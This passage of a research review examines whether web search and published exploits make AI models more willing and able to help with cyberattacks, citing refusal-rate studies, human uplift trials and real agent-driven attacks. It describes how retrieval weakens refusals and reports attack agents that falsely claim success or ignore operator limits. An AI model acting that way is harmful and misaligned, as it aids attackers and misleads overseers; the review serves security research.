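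A second study varied how much the models could search. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Averaged over the five models, using the same agent software for both kinds of retrieval, the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests were:

| Access | First set | Second set |
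|---|---:|---:|
| No retrieval | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% |
| Open web | 78% | 61% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval, whether from Wikipedia or the open web. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines steadily as access widens, but nearly all of the drop occurred when models gained access to Wikipedia, and moving to the open web added only about two points. If harmful web pages were the main cause, moving to the open web should have mattered more. The change from a plain model to an agent, with new instructions and a tool to use, may explain part of the drop. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering reversed less than half of the drop.

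*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests paired with 1,405 real web pages. The researchers chose the pages so that they could separate the effect of the page from that of the search. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 2.47 when the page was part of the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool, although only five of the eight models scored higher with the tool.

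Pages that warned against the harmful act also made the models more compliant, by an average of 25% compared with no page. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful content in the answers came from the models, not the pages. A relevant page seems to have led the models to give information they already had.

If the same thing happened with software flaws, an ordinary advisory with no attack code might be enough to make a model write an exploit it would otherwise refuse to write. Filtering PoCs out of search results would not prevent that. But writing a working exploit is harder than describing a crime in general terms, so a model that became more willing might still fail.

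### Blocking queries and pages

Zhan and colleagues tested filters at two of the steps in the table above. Their 7-billion-parameter agent, trained only to answer questions correctly, gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the StrongREJECT requests. Blocking unsafe queries reduced this to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced it to 35.2%. The agent could still give a harmful answer after reading only harmless documents, as in Nawal and colleagues' experiment.

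Training the agent worked much better. Zhan and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers, safe and helpful replies, and safe queries, which cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 0.2%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as a stricter judge, the rate was 5.9%, down from 40.6% before the safety training. The trained agent also refused 12.1% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 1.0%.

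A search tool can also refuse a query and explain why. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with questions that had no answer. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually accepted the refusal and gave fewer made-up answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory instead. This suggests that filtering queries is least effective for models that know enough to answer without searching. The questions were not harmful, though, so the result doesn't show that these models would write an exploit after a search engine refused to find one.

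### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of these results come from open models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the agents that produce working exploits. The results are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size. Even among the small models, the effect varied greatly, and it was almost absent in Zhan and colleagues' largest search agent.

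Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. With access to the open web, its refusal rate fell from 96% to 89% on the first set of harmful requests and from 75% to 57% on the second. Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several leading closed models. The effect is therefore not confined to open models, although GPT-4o-mini is now old.

Commercial services also have protection that these experiments left out. An external filter like the one in ExploitGym can stop a request before the model searches. Search should not change the result if the filter checks only the request. If it also checks the model's reply, it might allow a summary of a public page where it would block new attack code, or the page's contents might trigger it. Nobody seems to have measured which happens.

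### Rules on dual-use work and verified access

Security work is often dual-use, meaning that the same action can serve a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) sets out three categories of such work:

- Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could still help an attacker.
- High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, scanning on a large scale and autonomous searches for new flaws.
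- Harmful actions include making malware, stealing passwords or data, and combining exploits to attack other people's systems.

OpenAI trains the model to help as much as possible with dual-use work and to refuse certain harmful actions. A separate, fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model categorizes each reply and determines whether the user may see it. Accounts that trigger these systems often enough can face a human review, a warning, restrictions or a ban.

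OpenAI's categories depend on what a reply would let someone do. OpenAI has no separate rule for information that is already public, so publication alone doesn't determine whether a model may summarize an exploit. Explaining how a published exploit works could count as education, while running it against somebody else's server would be a harmful action.

Developers offer verified access because these rules also block some defenders. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August 2026 it announced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as checking patches and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised work such as confirming that an exploit works. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors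 what they do and requires legal declarations about their use. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a physical security key.

Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. Wang and colleagues used it and OpenAI's programme to switch off the filters for ExploitGym. They point out that this removes only the external filters, so a model can still refuse because of its training. Daybreak Red addresses this with a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

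### The argument from availability

A model that repeats an exploit anyone can find with a search engine seems to add little harm. Refusing would barely slow an attacker but would delay a defender who wants to check a patch. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) makes a limited version of this argument, that answering technically simple requests may give users little they couldn't get from an internet search.

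Their framework for deciding what to refuse also contains the main reply to that argument. It rates how much of an attack the model carries out, from almost none to nearly all. Finding flaws in a program counts as a minimal contribution, writing an exploit for a flaw as a meaningful one, and finding targets and attacking them as close to full automation. The model's contribution when it uses a public exploit can therefore be minimal or very large, depending on whether it summarises, adapts or runs the exploit.

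Experiments on exploitation support this distinction. PentestAgent found exploits more reliably than it ran them, and most of the exploits in CrossPloit needed changes before they worked on older versions. A model that makes such changes adds information that the published exploit did not contain.

The argument from availability is also weaker if models behave with exploits as they did in Nawal and colleagues' tests, where the harmful material came from the model's own knowledge. Anyone could read the page, but that doesn't show they could have found what the model added.

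The argument is strongest for flaws with a ready-made module in a tool such as Metasploit, where refusing to explain the module protects very little. Even then, a model can help someone who doesn't know which module to choose or how to configure it. Measuring how much this help adds beyond a search engine would require trials with people.

Linder and colleagues suggest that developers could distinguish between assisting a user and acting for them. A developer might let a model explain a published exploit but not run it. The framework relies on expert judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. They also rated requests individually, which suits search agents poorly because an agent can complete an attack through many steps that each contribute little.

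### How to test the hypothesis

A direct test would use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, each with a published exploit that the researchers have checked on an isolated machine. They would make the same requests under four conditions:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No search | How often the model refuses without help |
| Search available | The total effect of search |
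| The researchers supply the page with the exploit | The effect of reading it, without a search |
| The researchers supply an unrelated page | The effect of having any retrieved text |

Researchers would need to report separate results for requests to find, explain, adapt and run an exploit, and for runs with the external filters on and off. They should record the step at which each refusal occurred and test any code the model produced, since a model can comply with a request and still produce code that doesn't work. To separate willingness from ability, they would also have to confirm that the model could do the tasks without search, perhaps by testing it through a verified-access programme.

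The test should also include harmless requests, to show whether search changes how often the model refuses legitimate work. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), CyberSecEval 2 already measures how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones.

Counting only the requests that change from refusal to compliance would exaggerate the effect of search, because models don't answer the same way every time. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 requests without search, then complies with 45 of those 180 (25%) when it has search. If it also complied with 18 of the 180 (10%) when researchers repeated them without search, chance variation would account for 10 of the 25 percentage points.

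The test would not have to be very large. If search lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 different requests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, would take nearly 700 in each condition.

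## Trials with people who already have a search engine

Whether a model will help with an exploit matters only if its help lets people do better than they could without it. Anyone who searched for the BeyondTrust flaw after 10 February 2026 could have found Rapid7's PoC. A chatbot that returned a link to it would have saved them a few minutes, but one that explained why the code failed on their target might have helped much more. To measure uplift over a search engine, researchers have to give the comparison group one too.

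Search-only groups are getting harder to keep free of AI because search engines now show AI-written summaries with their results. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) describes an experiment with ten programmers, half of whom were barred from using AI. One of those five opened AI summaries twice by mistake. The researchers kept the participant's results because the summaries did not seem to have helped. If a whole control group read such summaries, the trial would probably understate what AI adds.

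### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with a technical background. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half could not use AI.

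The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The challenges involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The estimated effects of AI on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

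An effect of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. If each group had 40 novices, and 30% of those without AI and 48% of those with it finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. A trial with those numbers would need a true effect of about 30 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is weak evidence that the chatbots made no difference, and even weaker evidence that novices gained more than technical participants.

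Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping much with the rest of the attack. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The people who finished with AI may also have differed from those who finished without it.

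Refusals probably reduced the uplift, so people using a model without safeguards might have gained more. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say only that the control group had no access to AI. The trial measured uplift over a search engine only if that group could search the web. Otherwise, part of the 18 points may come from access to a search engine.

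### The same challenges with an agent

For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and usage fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

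The two studies used the same challenges but measured different things:

| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Chatbots with 2025 models | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Who instructed the AI | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
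| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The models solved them |

A chatbot helps a person, who has to understand its advice, type the commands, and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent can do nearly all of that work itself. The trial measured how much better people did with help, while the follow-up measured what an agent could do when researchers ran it. The follow-up had no novices and no control group, so it is not a second trial and does not contradict the first. The models had also improved between the two studies, so the results don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting the model run commands.

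The follow-up also has weaknesses as a test of the agent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on a target, so at least one run did not start from a clean machine, and its time and cost understate the work involved. They also write that the models were able to solve each challenge, which does not show how often they would succeed over repeated attempts.

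### When an agent's success becomes uplift for novices

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Let *q* be the share of novices who could get the agent working on the task, *s* the agent's success rate once they had, and *c* the share of novices who would succeed with only a search engine. If those who couldn't use the agent went back to the search engine, then:

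- Uplift over a search engine = *q* × (*s* − *c*)

On the harder challenges, *c* is probably close to zero, because almost everyone in the trial failed, including people with a chatbot. If *s* were close to 1, the uplift would roughly equal *q*. Even if only one novice in five could use the agent, the uplift would be about 20 percentage points on tasks where chatbots had made almost no difference.

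The RAND studies did not measure *q*. A novice would have to install the agent, keep access to an account, describe the task, and restart the agent when it stalled. They would also have to recognise false reports of success, which could be difficult given how often ReproBench's agents attacked an imitation of their target. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would find installation daunting, but note that a chatbot can help. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who breached at least 14 companies by giving agents mostly vague instructions. He used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer rather than installing his own, so his case does not show that a novice could set up the agent. A single case also cannot show what share of novices would succeed.

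The value of *s* would also be lower against many real targets. RAND's machines had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. In a longer UK AISI test, which simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%. Raising it takes no technical skill, so a novice with enough money could get the same benefit as an expert.

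Uplift does not necessarily lead to more attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers adopt these tools and how much damage they could do with them, as well as what the models can do.

### Earlier comparisons with web search

*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) describes one of the first experiments of this kind, in which four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games for a week in June 2023. For each level, they used either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other websites. ChatGPT seemed to help novices produce working commands faster, but it also gave them wrong answers that were hard for them to spot. Four people are too few to estimate an effect. The experiment also compared AI with a search engine, whereas an attacker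 can use both.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) made the more useful comparison. It recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in attacking systems and 31 in technical jobs without that expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. The model ran without moderation. Participants used it in a chat window, so they had to copy commands between it and their terminal.

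The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, breaking in, and gaining full control. They checked participants' self-reported progress against records of the commands participants typed. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%, or about a quarter of a phase per person. None of them gained full control in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

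Everyone used the model in the second hour, so even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The novices may have improved because they had just practised on another machine, but some sessions overran, which may have put people under more time pressure in the second hour. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines is unlikely to explain the result. To separate the model's effect from that of practice, they would also have had to give half the participants the model in the first hour.

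Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but such opinions had almost no correlation with the time people saved. One expert found the model good at judging possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try, a task for which a search engine might have been better.

### Newer studies with people

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies script kiddies, low-skilled attackers who mostly rely on other people's tools. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. The group with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

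A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less clear. A randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks, which is plausible, but the finding still depends on the method of analysis. They also found that weaker participants gained the most, though some of that could be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever help they have.

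A contest called NeuroGrid produced much more data, but teams chose whether to enter with AI instead of being randomly assigned. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Across all teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human-only team beat the best AI team. People who can build and run an agent may be more skilled or committed than the average entrant, so AI may not be responsible for the whole gap.

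Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The small effects in the hacking trials therefore don't mean that chatbots add little to a search engine in general.

### Whether the answers were already public

These studies are relevant to retrieval only if participants could have found an exploit or a solution online. In Hamin and Scott's experiment, they probably could, because the games were public and players often post solutions to such games. This helped the search engine compete with ChatGPT, but it wouldn't help against real targets, which don't have published walkthroughs.

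Meta used two public machines from the training site Hack The Box, where people commonly post solutions to older machines. Wan and colleagues withheld the machines' names, which made a complete solution harder to find, but participants could still look up the software they discovered. In one published exchange, a participant asks Llama about known weaknesses in a type of office printer, which they could also have looked up with a search engine. On the other machine, the way in was a password left in a backup file, so that step didn't require a published exploit.

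Che and colleagues designed their own tasks, so participants are unlikely to have found exact solutions, though they could probably find instructions for the general techniques. NeuroGrid's challenges came from a live contest, and solutions to contest challenges usually appear only after the contest ends.

The RAND researchers do not say in either summary whether solutions to their challenges were public. This matters most for the follow-up, because Claude Code can search the web by default. If solutions were online and search was on, the agent may have looked them up, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it repaired the bug in xz. If no solutions were online, the agent must have worked out much more by itself.

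Researchers could measure retrieval by giving people two kinds of target, some with a published exploit and some with only an advisory, and randomly assigning who can use AI. The uplift should be larger on the first kind if AI mainly helps people find and apply existing exploits, and larger on the second, where a search engine offers less, if AI mainly writes new ones. Such a trial would have to be much bigger than those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 30% to 45% on just one kind of target, researchers would need about 160 people in each group, as many as in RAND's whole trial.

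## What is observed in real attacks

Most of the trials with people used undefended practice machines. Records of real attacks come from live systems, but they aren't experiments. Some are accounts by investigators who found an attacker's files and saw how the attacker used AI. Others are statistics on how many vulnerabilities attackers exploit and how soon. The accounts describe particular attacks but don't show how common such attacks are, and the statistics cover many attacks without showing whether the attackers used AI.

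### A system that turned patches into attacks

In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the evidence came from a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It hosted exploit_agent, a program that used several language models. The program compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit.

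Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had not seen such a system as of its previous quarterly report. This time, Google could identify the use of AI from the program itself and its settings. A comment in Russian labeled the language model access keys as being for "auto-exploitation" and the project as a pilot.

The settings are good evidence of what the operator built the system to do, but weaker evidence that it worked. The server also held data stolen from victims, so somebody had broken into real organisations. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly link any of the stolen data to an exploit that the program wrote. Google also did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues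 warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says the attacker automated these steps "to gain unauthorised access to organisations", which could refer to the result or only to the aim.

People were still involved in these attacks. Somebody had to set up the program and supply the keys, and the operator seems to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for the stages after a break-in, which a person may have run. The phrase "without a human in the loop" therefore describes the steps from reading a patch to launching an exploit, and may not apply to the whole attack. In the same report, Google predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's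 *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. It used its short public statement of the finding, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), to promote its security product.

The program's design suggests that it derived exploits from patches, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows, but it may also have used published exploits. Google says in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* that language models are especially effective on patched flaws because attackers can concentrate on a small set of sources, including release notes, security research, proof-of-concept code, and the patched and unpatched versions of the software.

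### An agent that downloaded public exploits

A case from earlier in 2026 gives much clearer evidence that attackers' agents retrieve public exploit code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent had accidentally put the attacker's files online. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that, according to its session logs, the agent downloaded exploit code from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

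In one session in May, the attacker sent the agent an instruction through a messaging app, and the researchers found no further human input. The agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and found 84 Langflow servers on the internet. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because the server lacked the settings the exploit required.

The agent then looked for a better target. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026), it surveyed ten product families, searched GitHub for recent proof-of-concept exploits and chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks. It probed about 40 n8n servers and found three running a vulnerable version. The exploit had other requirements that those three servers and more than 50 further targets did not meet, and the agent compromised nothing.

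As with PentestAgent, the failures came after the agent had found an exploit. In the earlier formula, *f* was high and *u* was zero for this session, although one session is far too little data to estimate either. The failures are also weak evidence of the agent's skill, because a person using the same exploits on the same servers would have met the same obstacle.

The attacker had more success with manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations through a different flaw. Unit 42 reported that the attacker also ran commands on 11 other systems, but elsewhere it could confirm only three successful attacks in the whole operation. The Hacker News found no explanation for the discrepancy. Because the manual attacks used other vulnerabilities, they can't show whether the attacker was better at exploitation than the agent.

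### Hundreds of agents and one operator

An attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, showed in August 2026 that attackers can succeed on a large scale with agents. The security company GreyNoise found that the attacker had used agents to develop exploits for two disclosed flaws and to break into at least 395 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026), the attacker went from an empty workspace to control of the first victim's server in under four hours. During the main campaign, the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

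They were less successful once inside. In only 12 organisations, or 3%, did the attacker gain administrator rights over the whole network.

A person still directed the campaign. According to Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA*, the operator set the goals and decided what to do with each organisation after the break-in. At several organisations, nothing happened for days because the operator gave no new instructions. The agents also did not always follow instructions. The operator had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them.

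It is unclear how much the agents relied on other people's exploits. Hindustan Times reports that security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day after the flaws were disclosed, and that the mass attack came on the fourth day. If any of that code was public by then, the attacker's agents could have copied or adapted it. They could also have worked from the patches. The attacker tested the exploits on a private copy of PaperCut, which would have helped in either case.

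### Ready-made tools for attackers

Many attackers use agents that other people built. ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026, connects a language model to a command line and divides an intrusion among several agents. Its developer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. A tool like this is itself public attack code. A Metasploit module saves an attacker from writing an exploit, and ARTEX can also choose and run one for them.

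The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that activity after a break-in was confirmed at nine of them. A human operator gave the instructions throughout. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that ARTEX's agents sometimes falsely report success after failing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. ReproBench's agents also falsely claimed success when they attacked imitations of their targets.

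ARTEX works with models from many companies. The FBI found that attackers most often used cheap Chinese models, partly because these models showed no visible guardrails during such work. Stricter refusals by one developer may therefore do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another model.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial agent, in attacks on about 30 targets worldwide. The group used it to run complete attack chains, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*. Attackers were therefore giving agents a large role a year before Google's November report, but these accounts don't show how much the attackers gained from published vulnerability details.

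### How investigators recognise AI

Investigators rarely have logs as complete as those Unit 42 found. Unit 42 saw signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex to develop exploits, but even with those logs it could not confirm this, because the chat records were missing.

A company that runs a language model can see what its users ask. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) covers attackers' use of AI to exploit vulnerabilities. According to Secure Blink's summary, it includes a North Korean group that sent thousands of prompts to analyse CVEs and check whether published proof-of-concept exploits worked. This is direct evidence that attackers give models public vulnerability details, but it doesn't show that the models' answers led to a successful attack.

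The style of the code is weaker evidence. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Hive Security attributes that judgement to the exploit's tidy layout and long explanatory comments, which human attackers seldom write. But a model can add comments to an exploit that a person wrote, so style can't show who found the flaw or worked out how to exploit it. An attacker can also delete the comments, and investigators who rely on style will then miss the AI's role.

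Speed is also ambiguous evidence of AI use. No person could break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds by hand, but an ordinary script could, once someone had written the exploit and the list of targets. GreyNoise has stronger evidence because it identified the agent software and the model.

The known cases are also not a representative sample. Google and Unit 42 each got their information because a server had been left open. Investigators probably know less about careful attackers, whose agents may succeed more or less often than those in the known cases.

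### Google's exploitation statistics

Statistics avoid this dependence on a few careless operators. In September 2026, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined data from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The table below gives Google's counts of exploited vulnerabilities and monthly averages calculated from them:

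| Exploited vulnerabilities | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Others per month | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| High-risk total | 28 | 75 |
| High-risk per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The "others", mainly n-days, are the total minus the zero-days, assuming the total includes zero-days. On these figures, n-days account for about four of the seven extra exploited vulnerabilities per month. Google rounded its zero-day averages, so the n-day share of the increase could be between about 43% and 72%. That range is consistent with Google's view that n-days caused most of the growth, but does not establish it.

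Google's definition of a zero-day affects this calculation. Its review of zero-day attacks in 2025 counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. That could include a flaw the vendor already knew about, or one whose details were public before the patch.

A summary on the study's web page says that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. The study itself offers only a conjecture about attackers' use of AI, worded as "it is possible" in the passage TechRadar quotes. The counts alone can't test this conjecture because they don't separate attacks that involved AI from the rest.

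### The disputed figure of 20 hours

Time to exploit seems a better test, since AI should help attackers write exploits faster. Sergej Epp's Zero Day Clock project puts the average at under 20 hours. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, relied on this figure in a briefing about a turning point in the threat from AI. Help Net Security covered the briefing and also referred readers to Anthony Jones's critique of the data's relevance.

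An average like this is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. The period could start when somebody discovers a flaw, when the vendor announces it or when a patch appears, and it could end at the first working exploit or the first observed attack. For an administrator, a researcher publishing an exploit after 20 hours is very different from an attack after 20 hours.

Zero-days can also distort the average time to exploit because attackers exploit them before disclosure, which makes their times negative. If attackers exploited four flaws 30 days before disclosure and six others 21 days after it, the average would be 14.4 hours, although nobody attacked any of them in the 20 days after disclosure. Counting the four zero-days as zero would raise the average to 12.6 days. The average can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days, even if they take as long as before to exploit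 published flaws.

The average time from disclosure to first exploitation also tends to look too short for recent flaws, because slower attacks haven't happened yet. For flaws disclosed six months ago, the average can't include any that attackers will first exploit 18 months after disclosure. It also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited.

The security company VulnCheck avoids some of these problems by measuring the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure. In 2025 this was nearly a third of 884 vulnerabilities, up from about a quarter in 2024, according to longform.social. A few extreme values can't distort a share like this. But it combines zero-days with flaws that attackers exploited within hours of an announcement, and the announcement could have helped attackers only in the second group.

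### Other explanations for the rise

The growth in disclosures may explain much of the increase in exploitation. If 141 exploited flaws were 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, the total was about 61,000, or 7,600 a month. If 2025 had as many disclosures each month as January 2026, the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 were 0.21% of that year's total. The same percentage of the 2026 disclosures would be about 128 flaws, leaving only 13 of the 141 unexplained. If 2025 had fewer than about 4,600 disclosures a month, the share that attackers exploited fell in 2026.

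This calculation wrongly treats all flaws as equally attractive to attackers. The monthly number of exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk rose fourfold, much more than disclosures did. Attackers may have become better at choosing targets, or researchers may have published more dangerous flaws.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably discovered, half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes the difference largely to where researchers direct their agents. AI could therefore increase attacks even if no attacker used it, because defenders' agents find serious flaws that become public before everyone has installed the patch. The BeyondTrust flaw followed this path, although the attackers may also have used AI.

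Changes in detection and counting could also affect the trend. Google warns that its zero-day figures change as investigators discover past incidents, and that it doesn't see every attack. Investigators have had more time to find incidents from 2025 than from 2026, so the true increase may be larger than it looks. Better monitoring in 2026 would make the increase look larger than it is. VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws for 2025, about seven times Google's 127, so the count depends heavily on who does it and which flaws they include. A trend in one organisation's figures is more reliable than a comparison between two organisations, provided that its methods stay the same.

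Attackers were also getting faster for reasons that need not involve AI. Google says Chinese espionage groups have become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with otherwise separate groups, and that this had already greatly shortened the time between disclosure and mass exploitation. In its M-Trends report of March 2026, Google's subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates breaches, said it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The rise that VulnCheck measured between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of AI's influence.

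Researchers could test Google's suggestion by comparing different kinds of software. If AI helps attackers read patches, the time from patch to first attack should fall more for open-source programs than for devices whose software is difficult to obtain and run. A general increase in disclosures or better monitoring would be less likely to produce this pattern. The comparison would have to exclude zero-days and track every flaw for the same length of time.

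Fake exploits make it harder to tell when the first working exploit for a flaw appeared. PHP, a language used to build websites, received patches for two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of proof-of-concept exploits that didn't work then appeared online, and Google thinks language models probably wrote them. Anyone who dates the first exploit by the first published proof of concept would have to test each one to see whether it works.

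### Logs that would separate retrieval from derivation

To establish that public material helped an attack, investigators would need a dated record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. They could compare it with exploits that were public at the time:

| What the record contains | Most likely source of the exploit |
|---|---|
| The agent downloads a published exploit, then runs the same code | Retrieval |
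| The agent opens a published exploit, changes it and tests the result | Retrieval and adaptation |
| The agent compares the old and patched versions and tests its own drafts, without opening an exploit | Derivation |
| The agent does no research but writes code very similar to an exploit older than its training data | Recall |

Unit 42's logs fit the first row, at least for Langflow. To classify exploit_agent's work, investigators would need to know whether it opened any published exploits before writing its own.

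Investigators would need a complete record to tell whether an attack depended on a public exploit and whether the agent found it. If the agent used a model's built-in search, the attacker's machine may not have a list of the pages the agent found. The operator could also have found the exploit and pasted it into the agent's instructions, in which case the attack still depended on it even though the agent did not retrieve it.

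Victims' records can't reliably show how an agent obtained an exploit. They contain the requests that reached the server, and these can look identical whether the agent copied the exploit, recalled it from training or worked it out from the patch.

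## The value of public exploit details to defenders, and the dispute over publishing them

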